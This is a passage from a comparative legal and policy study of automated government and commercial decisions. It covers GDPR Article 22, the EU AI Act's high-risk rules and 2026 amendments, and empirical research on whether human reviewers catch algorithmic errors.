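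The Constitutional Council's limits have the same gap, since they also concern decisions based solely on an algorithm. France's disclosure rules cover partly automated decisions as well. Lanna, the French contributor, lists what the authority must tell Ms Tramp on request: how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights in her case, and the operations it performed. French law also treats source code as an administrative document that she can ask to see, so the authority would struggle to defend its refusal to show her the program.

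The Canadian directive does not bind local authorities, but the park kiosk system raises the same issue at the federal level. The officer's signature would not affect whether the directive applied, and neither discretion nor machine learning would rule the system out. If the system had 61 safeguard points, a person would have to make the final decision, but a 62nd would allow the software to refuse Ms Tramp by itself.

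Each test leaves out something that another covers. A fixed rule that cuts off a family's income can pass the German test as easily as one that sets a parking fee, whereas Canada's questionnaire would give the two rules different scores. Canada's score would let software exercise discretion over small matters, which German law forbids however little is at stake. The French test takes no direct account of the stakes, so a well-explained algorithm may decide both large and small matters.

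### Where legal systems agree about machine refusals

The study also includes a refusal with no official involved. A restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, applies online for a pandemic bonus, and the last page of the form tells her that she is ineligible. It gives no reasons, and she can't correct her entries or apply again. The facts come from the Netherlands, where the authority at first denied that such a page was a decision, which would have left the applicant with nothing to appeal. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled that the page was a decision.

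Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how legal systems would answer both cases. Nearly all would give Mrs Ratatouille a right to reasons, and most apply the same legal standards whether a person, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model produced the refusal. France's ban on algorithms that revise their own rules is therefore unusual.

Legal systems differ more on what an applicant may see. A court in Rome held in 2017 that an authority must hand over the source code, not just a description of the algorithm, and Italy's highest administrative court has since given no weight to a supplier's wish for confidentiality. American courts generally put the supplier's interests first. Austrian law requires the authority to explain the factors behind a refusal but not to disclose code. Dutch courts expect an authority to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind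 its decision without being asked, but an applicant who wants the standard data that the system uses for everyone must request them and explain why. For most applicants, the Austrian and Dutch explanations would be more useful than code, which few of them could read. Code mainly helps an expert who suspects that the official explanation is wrong.

Legal systems also differ on whether an authority may supply its reasons only in court. In China, evidence gathered after the decision cannot support it. A Dutch court may overlook missing reasons if the applicant has suffered no disadvantage. German law lets the authority add reasons later, but only those on which it actually relied. This is difficult for an authority that refused a licence because of a learned model's output, since a justification that an official works out afterwards is not an account of what produced that output. Fraenkel-Haeberle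 and Langer conclude that even if Germany relaxed section 35a, an authority could lawfully use a self-learning system only if it could reconstruct the main factors in each decision.

These answers are all lawyers' predictions about hypothetical cases. For example, the German contributors note that no German court has yet had to decide whether publishing source code counts as giving reasons.

### Can discretion be separated from applying a rule?

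The objection to the German approach is that applying a rule often takes judgement too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers a car, but somebody has to decide whether it covers roller skates. HMRC's staff had the same difficulty with payroll records.

Even specialists classify the same decision differently. Conticelli thinks the restaurant bonus involves little discretion because the criteria were fixed in advance. But as she reports the German answer, a court would find the refusal unlawful because the decision required a margin of discretion.

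Deciding whether a trader is "reliable" enough to stay in business takes judgement, but German courts treat reliability as a question of law with one correct answer, which they decide themselves. The authority therefore has no margin of judgement in the technical sense, and section 35a would not stop the legislature from letting software make the decision. Because the section's limit depends on how closely courts review a decision, it can leave the legislature free to automate decisions that need considerable human thought.

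Defenders of the German approach can reply that there are still clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary, and that lawmakers consider each field separately when they permit automation. This reply is convincing for tax tables but less so for questions of residence or reliability. The French approach lets the authority settle its criteria in advance and publish them, which makes its choices visible but risks fettering its discretion.

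Canada's directive measures risk, but its scope still depends on the same boundary. It covers software that replaces judgement but not software that applies a statutory age limit of 18. Under a directive like this, officials who sincerely regarded the averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme as arithmetic could have concluded that the scheme was not covered.

The most practical reply is to let software handle routine cases and pass the rest to an official. Estonia does this with forestry notifications. In two 2022 cases, complainants argued that the state had processed notifications automatically without a clear legal basis. The Tallinn Administrative Court found that the system exercised no discretion because it checked whether a notification complied with the rules and sent problem cases to an official for the full procedure. The court added that the complainants would have had a good case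 if they had shown that the system had missed such a problem. This arrangement can work without a perfect definition of discretion, but somebody has to check the cases that the software doesn't pass on, as Germany does with a random sample of tax returns.

### A dossier for each system

In the United States, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies document how much judgement each system leaves to people. An agency would compile a "Model and System Dossier" whenever it adopted a new AI system for making rules or deciding cases.

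The dossier would cover the system's purpose, its data, its measured error rates for different groups, tests designed to make it fail, plans for monitoring it, and what the agency can reconstruct about an individual decision. It would also list the officials responsible and every change to the system. If the agency left something out to protect a supplier's trade secrets, it would have to explain what was missing and why. Low-stakes systems would need less paperwork.

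Caputo also wants agencies to record whether a person reviews every output, how much freedom the reviewer has and whether she uses it. For the kiosk program, the authority would have to disclose how often its officials had rejected the program's output. If they had never done so in a thousand cases, a court would have good reason to doubt that they were deciding anything, though a very accurate program could lead to the same figure.

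The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file on which an American court reviews an agency's action, and the agency would disclose it on the same terms as the rest of the file. Applicants could challenge a decision on the grounds that the testing was inadequate or that the agency had ignored a known fault. This partly answers Das and colleagues' complaint that Canada's register gives people nothing to contest.

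Caputo would also require a new legal process, such as public consultation, when an update changes a system's behaviour so much that it amounts to a new rule. Canada's scope guide already treats a major modification as a new system, but it exempts retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions. The department itself decides whether the effect is significant, and HMRC's experience with its travel window suggests that an agency can easily overlook such a change.

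In return for the extra documentation, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. This could prevent much litigation, since one audit may support thousands of decisions. But a system that is right 98% of the time can pass its audit and still wrongly refuse someone a licence, so deferring to the audit could not replace responding to that person's evidence.

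## European Union rules on automated decisions and high-risk AI

National statutes that permit fully automated decisions, such as those in Germany and France, are subject to European Union law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts which decisions public authorities and companies may fully automate. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the companies that make certain AI systems and the organisations that use them. As of December 2026, the Act's main duties for software that screens job applicants or benefit claims do not take effect for another year.

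### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

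A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an official is involved. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities called for more than token human involvement, so it is not enough for an officer to routinely sign what the program produces.

Stopping a benefit or refusing entry to a country has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of "similarly" significant effects: an online loan application refused automatically and a job application rejected with no human involvement. Most film recommendations would have neither kind of effect.

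Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if Union or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a member of its staff intervene, and can also give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, which the CJEU has read as including at least the same rights. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data.

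An organisation normally has a month to tell a person what it has done about her request for human review, and the GDPR does not suspend the decision in the meantime.

Article 22 covers even simple software. It would have applied to Robodebt's division by 26, at least in the phase when no official checked the debts. A European government could have run such a scheme only under a law that authorised it and protected the people affected.

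### When a credit score is the decision

Organisations often split a decision, with one calculating a score and another acting on it. TLT's *SCHUFA case* describes how a German bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for information and asked it to erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights of the individual factors secret. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

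The bank could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision to OQ, and OQ could not get that explanation from the bank.

An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred a credit-scoring case to the CJEU, which ruled on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The CJEU sent the case back for that court to decide whether a German exemption for credit scoring applied.

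The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If an agency in a member state copied HMRC's matching of travel records, and its staff suspended payments to nearly everyone on the list without looking at other evidence, a claimant could argue that the match was the decision. A court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning from a credit score to a list of names.

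How much reliance counts as strong is still uncertain. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores may be following the score, or its staff may be checking other evidence that usually supports the same decision. The ruling also gives OQ rights against SCHUFA, where someone can correct her score, but only the bank can reconsider the loan.

### Explaining the result without handing over the algorithm

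The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle the scope of this right. The CJEU addressed it in February 2025, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract in Austria.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. A general description of the method was nearly useless to her because it could not explain why a good score had led to a refusal.

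In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU states that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every computing step would be enough. The Court suggests that a company might explain how far the result would have changed with different data.

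For example, a company could tell an applicant that she would have passed if its records had shown one address in the past three years instead of four. If three of those addresses belonged to someone with the same name, she would know what to correct. This kind of explanation is less helpful to someone whose data are accurate and who objects to the company using addresses at all.

A company cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides what the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure.

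### A hiring program under the AI Act

Article 22 protects a person who faces a decision, while the AI Act mostly regulates the system itself, beginning before anyone uses it. For example, a software company might sell a program trained on past hiring to rank job applicants, and a logistics firm might use it to choose 20 of 600 applicants for interview.

If a firm receives 600 applications and its recruiter opens only the 20 that software ranks highest, no person has decided about the other 580 applicants, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Consent is a weak basis for the automated decision because applicants can hardly refuse. The data protection authorities' guidelines accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need automatic shortlisting before it can offer anyone a contract. A firm with 600 would find it harder to argue that it needs this.

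The AI Act applies only if the program is AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not have been covered. The ranking program falls within the definition because it learned its criteria from data.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including recruitment), essential services (including public benefits and consumer credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

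Under the EU's AI Act, a maker can classify a listed system as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Software that puts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. A program that profiles job applicants to rank them would not, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

The maker itself decides whether this exemption applies, and must document its reasons and register the system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU reduced the information that the maker has to register, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The maker must still state which condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise why the system meets it. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a rejected applicant who consults the register will find less of the maker's reasoning to dispute.

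### What the maker and the employer must do

The maker of the ranking program must manage the program's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make the program record its operations automatically. The maker must also test the program's accuracy and security, write instructions for employers and run a quality management system. Once the program is on sale, the maker must monitor it and report serious incidents, including injuries and breaches of fundamental rights law.

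Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. The design should help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For our program, this could mean showing the recruiter the evidence behind each rank and letting her move an applicant up the list.

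Article 14 does not require a person to decide every case. A recruiter who watches the rankings for odd patterns could satisfy it without reading the 580 rejected applications. Article 22, however, requires either human review of individual rejections or a lawful exception.

Article 26 requires the logistics firm to follow the program's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also monitor the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers' representatives and applicants that it uses the program. A public authority that used a similar program for benefit claims would also have to register that use and assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand, which private employers generally don't have to do.

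Applicants gain a right to an explanation of the program's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the right in Article 22, this right applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so it would help someone whom a recruiter rejected after seeing that the program had ranked them low.

An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs may also become a maker without intending to, and take on all the maker's duties, including the assessment before use. Under the 2026 changes made by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, the chatbot's original supplier must give the employer documentation, technical access and information about known failures. But the supplier does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer would have to certify a system that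 it has little means of examining.

### How far the Act is from a licence

Before selling the ranking program, the maker carries out a conformity assessment. For most uses listed in Annex III, including employment, benefits and credit, the maker does this alone. It checks its quality system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark used on other European products and enters the program in a public EU database. No authority has to approve the entry.

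Makers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces at a distance or infers emotions, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body, which is an independent organisation (often a private company) that a member state has approved to test products. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, biometrics is currently the only part of Annex III where such bodies have a role.

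AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product. If that procedure requires a notified body, the manufacturer cannot lawfully sell the product without that body's certificate, which therefore works much like a licence. Where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by applying standards, they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, provided that the standards also cover the AI Act's requirements.

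This division fits the stakes poorly. A program that wrongly rejects benefit claims across a country can go into use on its maker's own declaration, while a biometric system may need outside certification. Self-assessment has practical advantages, since makers know their systems best and Europe has few testing bodies ready for AI, but a maker that misunderstands the law will repeat the mistake when it assesses its own system, as Australian officials did when they checked Robodebt.

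### Who can demand documents or stop a system

After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, take over most of its oversight. Several other bodies share the work.

| Body | Area | Information it can demand | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Makers and users of most AI systems | Documents and data; source code if other evidence is insufficient | Order correction, withdrawal or recall; impose or seek fines under national law |
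| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Some systems built on their maker's own general-purpose model; AI in very large platforms and search engines | Documents, explanations, access to the system and premises | Order compliance, withdrawal or recall; impose fines and daily penalties |
| Data protection authority | Personal data, including Article 22 | Any information it needs for its task | Ban the processing; impose fines |
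| Equality and other rights bodies | Laws on discrimination and other fundamental rights | AI Act files, through the market surveillance authority | Use their powers under other laws |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The Union's own institutions | Documents and access | Order changes; fine institutions |
| Notified body | Systems that need outside certification | Technical documentation, and tests where needed | Refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |

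The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but the lower for small companies. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaches of its Article 22. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency may face only an order to change its system.

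The 2026 regulation greatly enlarged the AI Office's role. If a company that develops a general-purpose model also sells a hiring program built on it, the AI Office supervises the company, while national authorities still supervise the employers. The AI Office would then check whether the program allows proper human oversight, and a national authority would check whether the employer has assigned someone competent to carry it out.

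A national authority that suspects the maker can ask the AI Office to act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave the office up to four months to say whether it will, which is longer than the entire period of HMRC's suspensions. Once it acts, the office can enter business premises, seal records and impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

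The regulation also changed how equality bodies obtain documents. They now request AI Act files from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the documents from the maker or user. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly. A body without that power depends on how quickly the authority responds.

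### What applies in December 2026

The Commission proposed two packages of changes in November 2025 under the name Digital Omnibus. The package on the AI Act became the regulation of July 2026. The Union's institutions are still negotiating the other, which covers the GDPR and related laws.

The first package postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

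| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; rules for setting up authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems sold before August 2026 |
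| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring, benefits and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, the maker of the ranking program does not yet have to assess or register it, and the logistics firm has no duty under Article 26 to assign an overseer. The regulation did not postpone the Act's rules on conformity assessment and registration, but they have no practical effect on the program until the classification rules apply.

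Some rules already affect recruitment. Employers may not use AI to infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission reads this ban as covering job applicants. Makers and users of AI systems must also support their staff in learning about AI. The 2026 regulation softened this duty, so they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge.

Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027. The duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU apply this exemption by type and model, so one lawful sale in November 2027 would let the maker keep selling the same version to new customers for years. Private employers that used it would also be exempt. The rule spares companies from rebuilding working products,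 but it also gives makers a reason not to improve an old design if the change would bring it under the Act. Systems for public authorities have the 2030 deadline instead.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The second package would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. For the logistics firm, it would no longer have mattered whether recruiters could have read 600 applications themselves.

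Supporters in industry called this a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Both were partly right, because the three exceptions would have remained but the contract exception would have covered many more decisions.

The proposal lost support during 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise omitted the change to Article 22. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft of June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

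On 21 October the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The 2018 text of Article 22 stays in force until the institutions adopt a new law.

### Platform workers and account closures

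The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22 for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. A worker's consent or contract cannot waive this requirement.

The directive also entitles workers to a written explanation of such a decision and lets them request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems on workers at least every two years. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

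Its main weakness, familiar from SCHUFA, is that a platform could have staff approve hundreds of suspensions a day on a program's advice. The directive counters this by requiring platforms to have enough staff with the competence and authority to override the system, and by protecting those staff from dismissal or other penalties for doing so.

### Does anyone have to show that oversight works?

The AI Act protects people who report breaches but not overseers who override a program. In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. She also complains that nobody specifies how companies should carry out the duty or how authorities should enforce it.

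Suppose the logistics firm's program rejects 580 applicants, 60 of them wrongly, and a recruiter checks a random 5% of the rejections. She will read 29 files, of which about three should be wrongful rejections. If she trusts the ranking and corrects none of them, the firm's records will still show a trained overseer with full authority and a working stop function. Articles 14 and 26 do not require her to catch a minimum share of errors, and in repeated experiments, reviewers have missed errors made by machines.

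Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and makers must test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance. An authority could read these provisions together and ask for evidence that overseers notice mistakes. But the maker chooses the measures, and its test staff may have far more time per file than a recruiter with 600 applications.

Another reply is that one legal threshold could not suit both a hiring program and a medical scanner, so the details belong in standards and guidance. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have partly answered McClune's complaint by also requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. Users who neglect the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. An authority will find it easier to prove that an employer assigned nobody than that the person it assigned was ineffective.

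The Act also has safeguards besides human oversight. Its rules on data and accuracy should prevent some errors, and investigators can use the logs to find others later. These safeguards make the Act valuable even if human oversight turns out to be weak, but they do not justify counting an untested overseer as a safeguard. The Commission's guidelines could recommend that employers test recruiters directly by adding applications with known ranking errors to the sample they review and recording how many errors they correct.

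## Experiments and field data on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision in its higher-risk systems, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee. Lawmakers who write such rules expect reviewers to correct the machine's mistakes. But reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and when a system is good they have many more chances to do so, because most of its decisions are correct.

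### When review adds errors

Suppose software makes N decisions for a benefits agency and gets a share e of them wrong. Officers review a share r, picked at random. They catch an error with probability d and overturn a correct decision with probability w. The number of wrong decisions that remain is

N[e(1 − rd) + (1 − e)rw].

If an automated system makes 100,000 decisions with a 5% error rate, 5,000 are wrong. If officers review every case and catch 30% of the errors, they correct 1,500. If they also overturn 2% of the 95,000 correct decisions, they add 1,900 errors. The agency ends up with 5,400 wrong decisions, 400 more than if nobody had reviewed anything.

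Review reduces the number of errors only if d/w is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the software's error rate and d and w are the shares of wrong and correct decisions that officers overturn. At an error rate of 5%, officers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The table shows the results when the same officers, with d at 30% and w at 2%, review software with different error rates.

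| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors after full review | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,680 | Impossible |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5,400 | 38% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,800 | 18% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 15,600 | 8% |

The share of cases reviewed does not affect the break-even point. If the officers checked a random half of the cases at the 5% error rate, they would add 200 errors instead of 400. Selecting the files most likely to contain errors helps much more. Suppose the agency can pick out 10,000 doubtful files that contain 2,500 of the 5,000 errors. With a tenth of the work of a full review, the officers would correct 750 decisions and spoil 150. That would leave 4,400 errors, including the 2,500 in files they did not review.

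The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept. If the 100,000 decisions are all refusals, full review prevents 1,500 wrongful refusals but causes 1,900 mistaken payments. That is worthwhile to anyone who thinks denying an eligible family its benefit is at least 1.3 times as bad as paying an ineligible one. With software that errs 1% of the time, they would have to think it at least 6.6 times as bad.

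### People working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

The larger figure is encouraging for an agency whose officers now decide unaided. A legislator who wants to add a reviewer to software that already decides needs a comparison with the software alone, and fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 results in the analysis included one. The averages also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and individual experiments differed widely. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Since the analysis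 covers only peer-reviewed work, most of the models in it are probably older than those in use in December 2026. If newer models make fewer mistakes, it will be harder for software with a human reviewer to do as well as the software alone.

Results from before the spread of generative AI are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. On average, the person and the AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. However, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, and did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

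One group of researchers used the same experimental design for spotting fake hotel reviews and for classifying pictures of birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time on the hotel reviews, and when they had the final say over the AI's answers, accuracy fell to 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. Agencies often automate a task because software does it better than their staff, and in this experiment human review lowered accuracy when the AI was better than the people.

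### Automation bias and selective trust

Automation bias leads people either to do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or to follow wrong advice although something in the file contradicts it (a commission error). Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews evidence that experts are susceptible too, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

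The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at adding numbers or at repaying money in a game.

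About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Those who worked without a model favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no gender preference. With the generic model, they favoured men, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

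Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The model's bias still affected their choices, but on average they earned no more than the group without a model. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model.

The experiment also shows why "error" is hard to define. The discriminatory hiring model was more accurate on the researchers' data than the fair one (91% against 85%), so a professional who wanted the best performer had a financial reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An agency therefore has to decide which errors reviewers should catch before it can measure whether they catch them.

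Gaudeul and colleagues used a conventional prediction model, but a University of Washington experiment produced a similar result with simulated suggestions based on the biases of three common AI systems. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified, and their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

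People do not always defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues extend, gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Whatever the source, they were more inclined to accept it when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Civil servants who took part in a later version, soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had exposed a discriminatory algorithm, neither favored the algorithm nor accepted predictions more readily when they fit the stereotype.

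In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may well catch errors that seem odd to them, but they will miss errors they would have made themselves. A single catch rate does not show this difference, which matters most when staff and software have the same biases.

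### Job centres, police and courts

Outside the laboratory, researchers often know only how many decisions officials changed. They can tell little from this override rate alone about how well officials catch errors. In the 5% example, officers overturn 3,400 decisions, or 3.4%, and leave 5,400 errors. If they had overturned 3,400 wrong decisions and no correct ones, the override rate would be the same, but only 1,600 errors would remain. A rate close to zero is easier to interpret, because officials who change almost nothing can catch very few errors.

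Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the designers meant the system to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. In practice, many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, and the rules made profiles difficult to change. Other clerks treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

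The clerks' questions also limited what they could learn. Clerks had to fit each reply in a seemingly open-ended interview into a fixed list, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and the standard answers from interviewees, to prevent abuse. Interviewees who did not know the options could hardly point out that the clerk had picked the wrong one. In a later study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) attributes the way staff oversaw the algorithm to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition.

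Green collects field evidence from policing and criminal justice. London police who had to check the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

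Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's errors. They had the report itself to compare with the score, while HMRC's staff had little besides the travel match, and about 60% of their suspensions were wrong. At that error rate, even officers who overturned 2% of the correct results would have done more good than harm if they caught more than about 1.3% of the wrong ones.

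### Cover for a bad system

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He objects mainly that such rules let agencies adopt systems that politicians and the public would reject without the reassurance of human review.

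Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, and relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He argues that a court that distrusts the score should keep it from judges until someone improves it.

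Review rules also shift blame to lower-ranking staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

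Green proposes that an agency justify in writing any algorithm it wants to use for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the planned human checks work. The agency would have to publish the justification, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. Adding a human reviewer would not make an unsuitable algorithm acceptable.

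Green's test would have caught the Detroit system, but it could also block useful ones. Officers may make fewer mistakes with a program than without it, as Vaccaro and colleagues found on average, but still be bad at noticing when the program is wrong. The agency would then have to go back to unaided officers and accept more errors. Green could reply that the agency should redesign the process until the checks work, or drop the claim that a person protects the claimant. The test also requires evidence before the agency has used the system, though a trial on closed cases could supply some of it.

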